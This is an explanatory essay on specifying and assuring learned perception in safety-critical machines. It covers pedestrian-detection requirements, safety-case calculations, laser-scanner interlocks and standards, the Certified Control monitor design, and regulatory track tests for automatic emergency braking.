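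The meaning of "valid scenarios" depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian must be upright, so the requirement doesn't cover a person who has fallen on the road.

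To decide whether the network has "identified" someone, Borg and colleagues compare the rectangle that it draws with the correct one:

$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{\text{area inside both rectangles}}{\text{area inside at least one rectangle}}$$

After discussion, the team decided to count a score of 0.5 or more as a correct identification and a lower score as a false positive. In one example, the network found a pedestrian but drew a much smaller rectangle than the correct one. The correct rectangle extended far down because of a pixel or so below the arm. The detection scored 0.3 and so counted as a false positive, although braking would have been right if the person was in the car's path.

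A simulator makes all the terms in these requirements precise, but it doesn't supply the premise that a prover needs. SMIRK's tests establish error rates for a finite set of simulated images of three figures, and a prover could use those rates only with a further assumption about when misses occur.

### Fifty centimetres and five pixels

The 50-centimetre limit comes from a 2020 study of pedestrian crossings by Gauerhof and colleagues. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) quotes the derivation, which starts from the requirement that the car stop if a pedestrian is crossing and ends with the requirement that perception locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres.

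This requirement is the closest of these to what a proof can use, because it bounds the error. If it held for every image, the braking car's threshold would rise by only half a metre, though the proof would still need a separate assumption about missed pedestrians.

Engineers also have to define "position". Hawkins and colleagues point out that a pedestrian is an area of coloured pixels, sometimes partly hidden, rather than a single point. Their example of a labelling rule uses the part of the body closest to the roadway. For a person with outstretched arms, a rule that uses the centre of the body could give a position more than 50 centimetres away, so two careful annotators following different rules could disagree by more than the permitted error.

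The guidance also gives an example that permits an error of 5 pixels in each image. For SMIRK's camera, which has a focal length of about 900 pixels, this corresponds to 44 centimetres sideways at 80 metres, close to the other limit, and less than 6 centimetres at 10 metres. The two requirements are therefore equivalent at only one distance.

The difference is larger for a runway. Suppose an aircraft with the same camera is approaching a runway 45 metres wide from 2,300 metres away. The near edge of the runway is 17.6 pixels wide in the image. If the network places each end of that edge 5 pixels too far inwards, the edge appears 7.6 pixels wide, and the distance calculated from the width alone is about 5,300 metres.

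It is better to start from the accuracy that the landing system needs and work back to the pixels. If the aircraft's orientation is known and its sideways position may be wrong by at most $\epsilon$ metres at distance $D$, the permitted error in pixels is

$$\frac{900\,\epsilon}{D}.$$

An $\epsilon$ of 5 metres corresponds to about 2 pixels at a distance of 2,300 metres and 15 pixels at 300 metres. Such a requirement defines the correct output but doesn't specify how the runway looks in snow or glare.

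### From crashes to missed frames

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AMLAS guidance divides the argument for a learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The safety case for SMIRK follows this guidance and includes all 34 documents it prescribes.

Engineers have to take the acceptable level of risk from regulations, comparable systems or expert judgment, and then translate it into properties that they can measure on a network. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the explicit requirements that developers can test. They write that it is very hard to formalise a credible set of concrete requirements, let alone a complete one, for an open environment.

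Salay and colleagues found that published safety cases usually left out the step between crashes and detection rates. One template contained a claim about the number of crashes per million miles and another about the share of traffic lights that a network identifies, but no calculation linked the two. Their own method fills this gap by splitting the probability of a crash caused by perception into three factors:

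$$P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{dangerous misses} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{both}).$$

They worked this out for a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A network detects vehicles in data from a laser scanner, ten times a second. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Find the dangerous number of misses.** Tracking software remembers the stopped car until the network has missed it nine times in a row. In the worst case, losing it for another 0.48 seconds, or five frames, interrupts braking long enough to cause a crash. At least 14 misses are therefore necessary.
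2. **Measure the miss rate.** The network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues used upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%.
3. **Calculate the chance of a dangerous approach.** The longest approach takes 55 frames. If misses are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance of at least 14 is

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, p^l (1-p)^{55-l}.$$

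This gives about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. The average, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is about 1 in 10,000.

4. **Include how often the scenario occurs.** Salay and colleagues assumed one stopped car every 500 metres and cautiously treated every approach with 14 misses as a crash. The bound on the crash probability is then $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame.

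Each frame covers only 1.11 metres, so the bound allows about one crash every 5,000 kilometres from this hazard alone. The true rate may be far lower, because several steps in deriving the bound are deliberately conservative.

The calculation also shows that more testing would help in crowded scenes. They contribute 89% of the bound, even though their measured miss rate was slightly lower than that of ordinary scenes. Tests covered only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. If tests covered as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the measured rate stayed the same, the bound would fall to roughly an eighth of its current value.

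An engineer can also reverse the calculation, starting from an acceptable crash rate to find the highest permissible miss rate. Like a perception contract, this rate excludes errors that don't affect braking. Unlike SMIRK's 93%, a requirement derived this way is justified by an acceptable crash rate.

The weak point is again the assumption that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues concede fails for unusual cars. Suppose the network misses one in every thousand stopped cars in every image. The chance of a dangerous approach is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound, but the measured miss rate hardly changes. The crash rate is derived mathematically from the miss rate, but the derivation depends on an assumption about the images that nobody can prove.

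### Requirements from human vision

People drive without a formal definition of a pedestrian, so *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human eyesight as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's ability to recognise what it shows, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

The first step is to choose which image transformations to consider. Hu and colleagues compared 50 from existing software with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They found 45 relevant to safety and chose eight, including frost, blur, brightness and noise.

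They also needed a scale for the size of a change that matches human perception. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, while brightening a pale one makes them harder to see, so the same setting can have opposite effects. They used VIF, an existing score of image quality that agrees well with human opinion and equals 1 for an image as good as the original. For a visible change that makes the image worse, the size of the change is

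$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}.$$

Invisible changes and improvements count as zero. About 2,000 people then took part in experiments on recognising cars in altered images. From the results, Hu and colleagues estimated how large $\Delta_v$ can become before human performance suffers. For frost, they arrived at two requirements:

- For changes up to 0.84, the network's accuracy must be no lower than on the original images.
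- For changes up to 0.91, the share of images on which the network keeps its original answer must not fall.

These ranges are much wider than those in proofs of local robustness. They are also justified by measurements of people, whereas the radius in a robustness proof usually depends on what the verifier can handle. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers and report that their requirements exposed weaknesses that existing methods missed. One of the classifiers, the widely used ResNet50, failed to recognise cars in some altered images that gave people no difficulty.

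They call the requirements "machine-verifiable", meaning that software can generate altered images and run the tests automatically, not that a prover can establish the result for every image. The requirements are also relative to the network's performance on the original images. A network that recognises 60% of cars in both clear and frosty images meets the accuracy requirement. A network that gives the same answer to every image meets the other requirement, just as it would meet local robustness. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement for performance on the original images.

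Human vision is also no standard for conditions where people see badly. A driver may miss someone in a dark coat at night, but a car with radar and a laser scanner could be expected to do better.

### A pedestrian away from the crossing

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away and could easily have stopped.

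The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it could treat a person moving steadily across the road as a stationary object that had just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

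A stricter limit on missed pedestrians would not have corrected this design, because the limit would apply only to the situations that engineers had listed, and they would have drawn their tests from the same list. The examples in this section have similar omissions. The example requirement in the AMLAS guidance covers pedestrians "on or close to the crossing", which would leave out Herzberg. SMIRK's ODD excludes bicycles, and no figure in its catalogue is pushing a bicycle.

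Seshia and colleagues proposed a system-level rule to keep a minimum distance from any object. This rule would have applied to Herzberg however the software classified her. But the car would still have had to predict her path to follow the rule, and testers would have had to think of a person walking a bicycle across a dark road to discover that the car couldn't predict that person's path.

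## Why do fielded systems rely on testing, independent sensors and physical interlocks?

A safety laser scanner beside a factory robot doesn't classify what it detects, whereas the Uber car in Tempe had to classify Elaine Herzberg before it could predict her path. The scanner sweeps an infrared beam across the floor, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and stops the robot if a reflection comes from inside a preset zone. A light curtain, a row of parallel beams between two posts, stops the machine when something interrupts a beam. Both are interlocks, which stop motion on a simple physical condition regardless of what the robot's software has computed.

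The condition is met when an object above a stated size is inside a stated zone. Every person in the zone meets this condition, so it can be specified without defining "person".

### A test piece in place of a person

The current standard for safety laser scanners is IEC 61496-3. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) defines detection capability as the "ability to detect the specified test pieces in the specified detection zone". For a scanner that monitors a flat area, the test piece is a cylinder whose diameter equals the smallest object the scanner must detect. The standard applies to diameters from 30 to 200 millimetres. In simplified form, with $s$ as the diameter, $Z$ as the zone and $t$ as the response time, the specification is

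$$\text{for every object } o:\quad \text{diameter}(o) \ge s \;\wedge\; o \in Z \;\Rightarrow\; \text{stop signal within } t.$$

The scanner's requirement has the same structure as $\Phi(p) \Rightarrow \Psi(N(p))$, but its input condition is in millimetres instead of pixels. A dark coat is still harder to detect than a white one. For the scanner, though, dark means that the cloth reflects a small share of infrared light, and a tester can cover the test cylinder with material that reflects the same share. Other tests in the standard expose the scanner to lamps, reflective backgrounds and a second scanner of the same design, or introduce faults into its electronics.

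These tests don't prove that the scanner detects every object, and the standard uses a minimum probability of detection. But a tester can always tell whether the scanner's output is correct, and the list of conditions that could cause errors is short enough to work through. This is partly because the standard excludes outdoor use and any complex classification of the detected object.

### Where to draw the boundary

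Another standard, ISO 13855, gives the distance between the boundary of the zone and the hazard. ISO (2024) lists the third edition, from November of that year, as the current one. Its basic formula, as the safety equipment maker Pilz presents it in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is

$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z.$$

Here $Z$ no longer stands for the zone. The terms are:

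- $K$, the speed of the approaching person, which is 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a moving arm
- $T$, the time from detection until the machine has stopped
- $D_{DS}$, the distance a person can reach past the boundary without triggering the device
- $Z$, allowances for measurement error and similar effects

DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through an example in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026). A sensor above an industrial robot monitors a cylindrical space around it, and the robot stops within 0.3 seconds. A person walks 480 millimetres in that time. The sensor reliably detects objects 70 millimetres thick, which is too coarse for an arm, so the calculation adds 850 millimetres for an outstretched arm. It adds another 50 for position error and 70 because an object may have to be completely inside the zone before the sensor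 detects it:

$$S = 1600 \times 0.3 + 850 + 50 + 70 = 1450 \text{ mm}.$$

A sensor that can detect objects 55 millimetres thick would detect the upper arm, so only the forearm and hand could get through undetected. This reduces the reach to 388 millimetres and the total to 973. A much coarser sensor with a limit of 200 millimetres needs only 130 millimetres more than the one with a limit of 70.

This argument is the same as the braking car's, except that the person approaches and the machine has to stop in time. The proof also needs an assumption about how the person moves. The earlier edition of the standard, ISO (2010), describes its approach speeds as proven in practical experience and does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 1,200 millimetres in 0.3 seconds, instead of the assumed 480 millimetres. The formula may still leave enough room,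 but it doesn't guarantee it.

### Stopping for boxes

The scanner can't distinguish a person from a box, so it stops the robot for both. It can't distinguish a person from the floor either, so DGUV advises ending a three-dimensional zone slightly above the floor. This leaves a gap that someone could crawl through. If the device only has to detect people who enter with their whole body, the gap may be at most 200 millimetres high, or 300 if a risk assessment supports it.

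Unnecessary stops can also make a site less safe. In the insurers' virtual-reality study of an assembly task, some workers kept well away from the zone, while others took shortcuts through it when the interruption was minor. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard, without corners that stick out into natural walking paths, because a zone that gets in the way gives workers a reason to bypass it.

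If a camera with a neural network could cancel the scanner's stop whenever it recognised the box, safety would depend on the network never mistaking a crouching worker for a box, and no specification defines that mistake. But the network can safely make the robot more cautious, for example by slowing it before anyone reaches the zone.

### Certified Control

A car on a public road can't stop for everything nearby, and some of the objects it meets, such as snowflakes, are harmless. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) try to keep the scanner's simple physical condition while complex software does the interpretation. They divide the car into a small trusted base, on which safety depends, and everything else, which may fail without causing a crash. The base contains the sensors, a small monitor, the low-level controls and the actuators such as the brakes.

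They leave perception out of the trusted base because it has no clear specification and the networks are too large for verification tools.

One alternative is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues initially found this attractive but rejected it. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small enough for a proof), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions), and they argue that a monitor that interprets the scene itself can't be all three. Suppose it reads a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to many points, while snow is falling. Software that recognises snowflakes would make the monitor too complex to verify, but without it the monitor needs a crude threshold. If it brakes only when at least 10% of the points are close, it misses a motorcycle that covers fewer. If the threshold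 is much lower, it brakes for snow on an empty road. This argument from experience explains why simplifying perception doesn't automatically make it trustworthy, though a clever enough filter might satisfy all three requirements.

Certified Control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main software proposes an action and submits a certificate, a selection of sensor readings that show the action to be safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the software can choose among them but can't invent any. For driving ahead, the procedure is:

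1. The lidar measures the distance to many points. Each reflection is evidence that the straight line from the lidar to that point is clear.
2. The main software removes the points that it considers snowflakes and submits the rest in horizontal rows.
3. The monitor checks that every remaining point is at least one stopping distance away, that the rows cover the width and height of the lane, and that the gaps between points are small enough.
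4. If a check fails, the monitor blocks the action.

The proof rests on a simple fact about points on a line. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the horizontal positions of the points in one row, and suppose that

$$|x_1 - \text{left}| \le \delta, \qquad |x_{i+1} - x_i| \le \delta, \qquad |x_n - \text{right}| \le \delta.$$

Then every stretch of the lane wider than $\delta$ contains at least one point. With $\delta$ at 20 centimetres, an obstacle 30 centimetres wide can't fit between two neighbouring points. If it is also taller than the largest vertical gap and closer than the stopping distance, it blocks at least one of the lines, and the certificate fails. The certificate also fails if the main software mistakes a branch for snow and removes its points, because the hole left behind is too large. So the perception software can make a dangerous mistake without causing the car to drive into the branch.

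The lines spread out from the lidar, so the space they clear is a pyramid that reaches the full width of the lane only at the stopping distance. If the lane is 3 metres wide and the stopping distance is 20 metres, the cleared space 5 metres ahead is 75 centimetres wide. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out a person 5 metres ahead who has just stepped off the kerb.

### What the experiments found

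Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. When they altered the main software so that it wrongly filtered out thin plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificates.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificates had 2,162, including libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor meets its specification, and a solver confirmed the fact about gaps for rows of up to 99 points. This is good evidence that the trusted part can be small. The driving tests used a few props and produced no error rates, so they are only a demonstration. The implementation also assumed that the car was always at its top speed and did not yet sign the lidar readings.

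Like the scanner, the certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, because both leave the same hole. It can also miss a tall, thin object such as a pole.

In a second certificate, for lane markings, the main software submits a camera image and the lines it has identified, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and aligned with bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines. It also failed when traffic hid the markings or when they had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car.

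Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking. To test a similar case, Jackson and colleagues put one strip of tape on a raised platform so that the camera image showed a plausible lane. A third certificate, which added lidar points, revealed the false lane because the strip was not at ground level. But the software that located the ground was too complex to verify and had to stay in the trusted base.

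### Track tests and assurance rules

Regulators have not found a definition of a pedestrian either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) traces the US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, to a law in which Congress ordered minimum performance standards (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The final rule of May 2024 requires new light vehicles to detect and react to an imminent crash with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian.

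On the test track, an adult or child mannequin takes the pedestrian's place, as the cylinder does for a scanner. The mannequin crosses the car's path, appears from behind parked vehicles, or stands or moves in the lane, and the car must not touch it. Some tests take place in darkness. Others check that the car does not brake without reason. Test scenarios can also contain errors, and in November 2024 NHTSA corrected one in the scenario where the pedestrian appears from behind parked vehicles.

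The mannequin is only partly comparable to the scanner's test cylinder. The scanner responds to size and reflected light, so anything at least as large and reflective as the cylinder should trigger it. A network that recognises the mannequin may respond to its outline, gait or clothes, so nobody knows which real pedestrians the mannequin represents.

The tests are nevertheless demanding. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency expressed concern that US manufacturers, which certify their own vehicles, might be unable to do so in time and would then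 be barred from selling them. The agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the extension were already in force, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule.

European aviation guidance puts more weight on how developers build the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists pilots or works in a team with them. EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain, show that their data represent it, and measure performance on data kept out of training. It calls this process learning assurance. EASA also accepts that applicants may be unable to explain or assure a network fully, and lets them reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring the network in operation. In November 2025 the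 agency opened a consultation on formal rules for trustworthy AI.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets requirements for the safety functions around industrial robots, including how reliable each must be. If people share the robot's space, the designer can have it slow down and stop before anyone comes too close, or limit the force with which it could hit someone. Neither option requires the software that plans the robot's movements to be correct. A designer can therefore add a learned vision system for finding parts without making the safety argument depend on it.

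### What overrides the network in practice

Openpilot is a driver-assistance system that drivers install in ordinary production cars. A network reads the camera images and plans the car's path. A separate microcontroller sits between the computer running the network and the car. It blocks steering and acceleration commands outside fixed limits, and ends automatic control when the driver presses the brake. The limits are inequalities on measurable quantities, so engineers can specify and test the microcontroller's code thoroughly. But the microcontroller has no information about pedestrians, so if the network misses one, the driver has to notice.

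The best-known example for aircraft landing is a test programme. Airbus announced in 2020 that an A350 had taxied, taken off and landed automatically using image recognition, with pilots on board who could take over. Of the programme's more than 500 flights, about 450 were used to collect video and six to test the automatic functions. Airliners that land automatically in regular service usually follow radio signals from equipment beside the runway.

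The Danish company MiR sells a driverless pallet truck for factories and warehouses, the MiR1200 Pallet Jack, whose vision system uses a neural network to find pallets. The network guides the forks, while safety laser scanners stop the truck if something enters the zone they monitor. A wrong estimate from the network can make the truck miss the pallet, but it does not switch off the scanners.

### Is the missing specification the cause?

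Engineers would want independent protection even if perception had a formal specification, because software can have bugs and hardware can break. Interlocks are older than learned perception. ISO 13855 already covered light curtains and laser scanners in 2010, before neural networks had become the usual way to recognise objects in images. Factories installed these devices around robots that repeated a fixed, fully known movement. The Boeing 777, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, runs a complex flight controller together with a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747. Control laws are formulas, so Boeing had a specification, but it still added the second controller.

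Fielded systems would rely on testing even if learned perception had a formal specification. Most software with a clear specification is also tested rather than proved correct, largely because proofs take so much work. seL4, the verified core of an operating system, needed about 200,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code, and the work took 25 to 30 person-years.

Legal requirements also encourage testing. US law requires NHTSA to state vehicle standards in objective terms, and the agency regulates even ordinary brakes through measured stopping distances. Brakes are far easier to specify than pedestrians, so NHTSA would probably have chosen track tests for emergency braking even if pedestrians were easy to specify. Liability may give manufacturers another reason to prefer a stop they can easily explain in court, but the evidence here doesn't isolate its effect.

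The effect of researchers' habits is also hard to separate from other causes. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply mathematical specification or verification to robots. Only 31 dealt with a learned component, with no more than six in any year. The lack of a specification could explain the small number, but so could networks that are too large to verify or researchers' preference for familiar problems.

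Network size is the most serious competing explanation, because Jackson and colleagues name it alongside the missing specification. Their lidar certificate can't be used to separate the two explanations, since its monitor avoids both problems. Size is not the obstacle for their lane certificate, whose monitor has only 325 lines, including library code, and uses no neural network. Yet they consider it inherently less trustworthy than the lidar certificate, because lane markings are a social convention while a lidar reflection is a physical fact about free space. Serrano and colleagues' lane-marker study supports the same conclusion, since they still needed a stand-in for the camera even with a network small enough for a solver.

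The lack of a full specification is only part of the explanation. Runway geometry comes close to providing one, yet automatic landing by camera still hasn't replaced radio guidance in regular airline service. This is probably due more to the effort of certification and the existence of a proven alternative than to the lack of a description of snow and worn paint.

The lack of a specification best explains why the protection takes the form it does. Boeing could build a simpler second controller because it knew what a correct controller does. Engineers who build a second pedestrian detector still have no specification, and both detectors may miss the same pedestrian in a dark coat. This gives them a strong reason to base the override on something other than recognition, such as the distance to any object, a limit on steering, or a person's judgment. The missing specification also explains why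 testers can work through a finite list of conditions for a scanner but not for a pedestrian detector.

### Rare events and software updates

Tests give little information about failures that are rarer than the tests are numerous. If fatal crashes occur independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, a fleet therefore needs

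$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

miles without a fatal crash. Jackson and colleagues cite a figure of 275 million miles for matching human drivers in the United States, who have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. (The formula gives 275 million for a rate of 1.09.) If one fatal crash happens along the way, the requirement rises to about $4.7/r$, or 435 million miles.

Waymo had reported 20 million miles when Jackson and colleagues wrote. It has since passed 100 million without a human driver, so the 275 million miles that the statistical argument requires are now within reach of a large fleet. But the argument applies only to the software that drove those miles, and Jackson and colleagues point out that any change to the code invalidates it. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day needs almost four years to reach 275 million miles. If the company updates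 the software every month, each version drives about 6 million.

A small update to a network presumably leaves most of the old test evidence relevant, but retraining can alter the network's answer on any image. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to an ordinary program affects, whereas without a specification for the network they can only look for new errors by testing again. Leahy and colleagues add that collecting enough real-world data to confirm a low accident rate means operating unverified systems for a long time.

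### When stopping is dangerous

An interlock requires a safe state that the machine can reach quickly. For a robot arm, that is usually standstill. For a moving vehicle, the separation distance also has to include the distance the vehicle itself travels. If the person's direction of approach is unknown, Pilz gives this extra term as

$$S_M = v_0 T - \frac{b\,t_m^2}{2} + \frac{a\,t_r^2}{2},$$

where $v_0$ is the initial speed, $b$ the deceleration, $t_m$ the braking time, $a$ any acceleration before braking starts, and $t_r$ the response time.

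For the braking car at 15 metres per second, with a response time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 2.5 seconds, $S_M$ is 20.25 metres, the same as the threshold in the original proof. A person walks another 4.2 metres in those 2.6 seconds. The car would therefore have to stop whenever anything came within 24.4 metres, before adding the allowances for reach and measurement error. On a city street, this would include parked cars, lamp posts and everyone on the pavement, so an interlock that ignores what objects are would prevent the car from driving.

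Stopping on a fast road can cause a crash. Land Line reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023 after 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked automatically with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truck drivers have also described systems that reacted to the shadow of an overpass. An aircraft can't stop in the air. It can abandon a landing and try again, but its fuel limits the number of attempts.

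These machines need a fallback other than stopping, and Leahy and colleagues note that the right one is hard to identify and verify. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, for example, but it can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous roads or stop altogether. Many fallbacks also depend on perception. To stop safely beside a motorway, a car has to find the hard shoulder and check that nobody is standing on it, often with the same cameras whose failure made the stop necessary.
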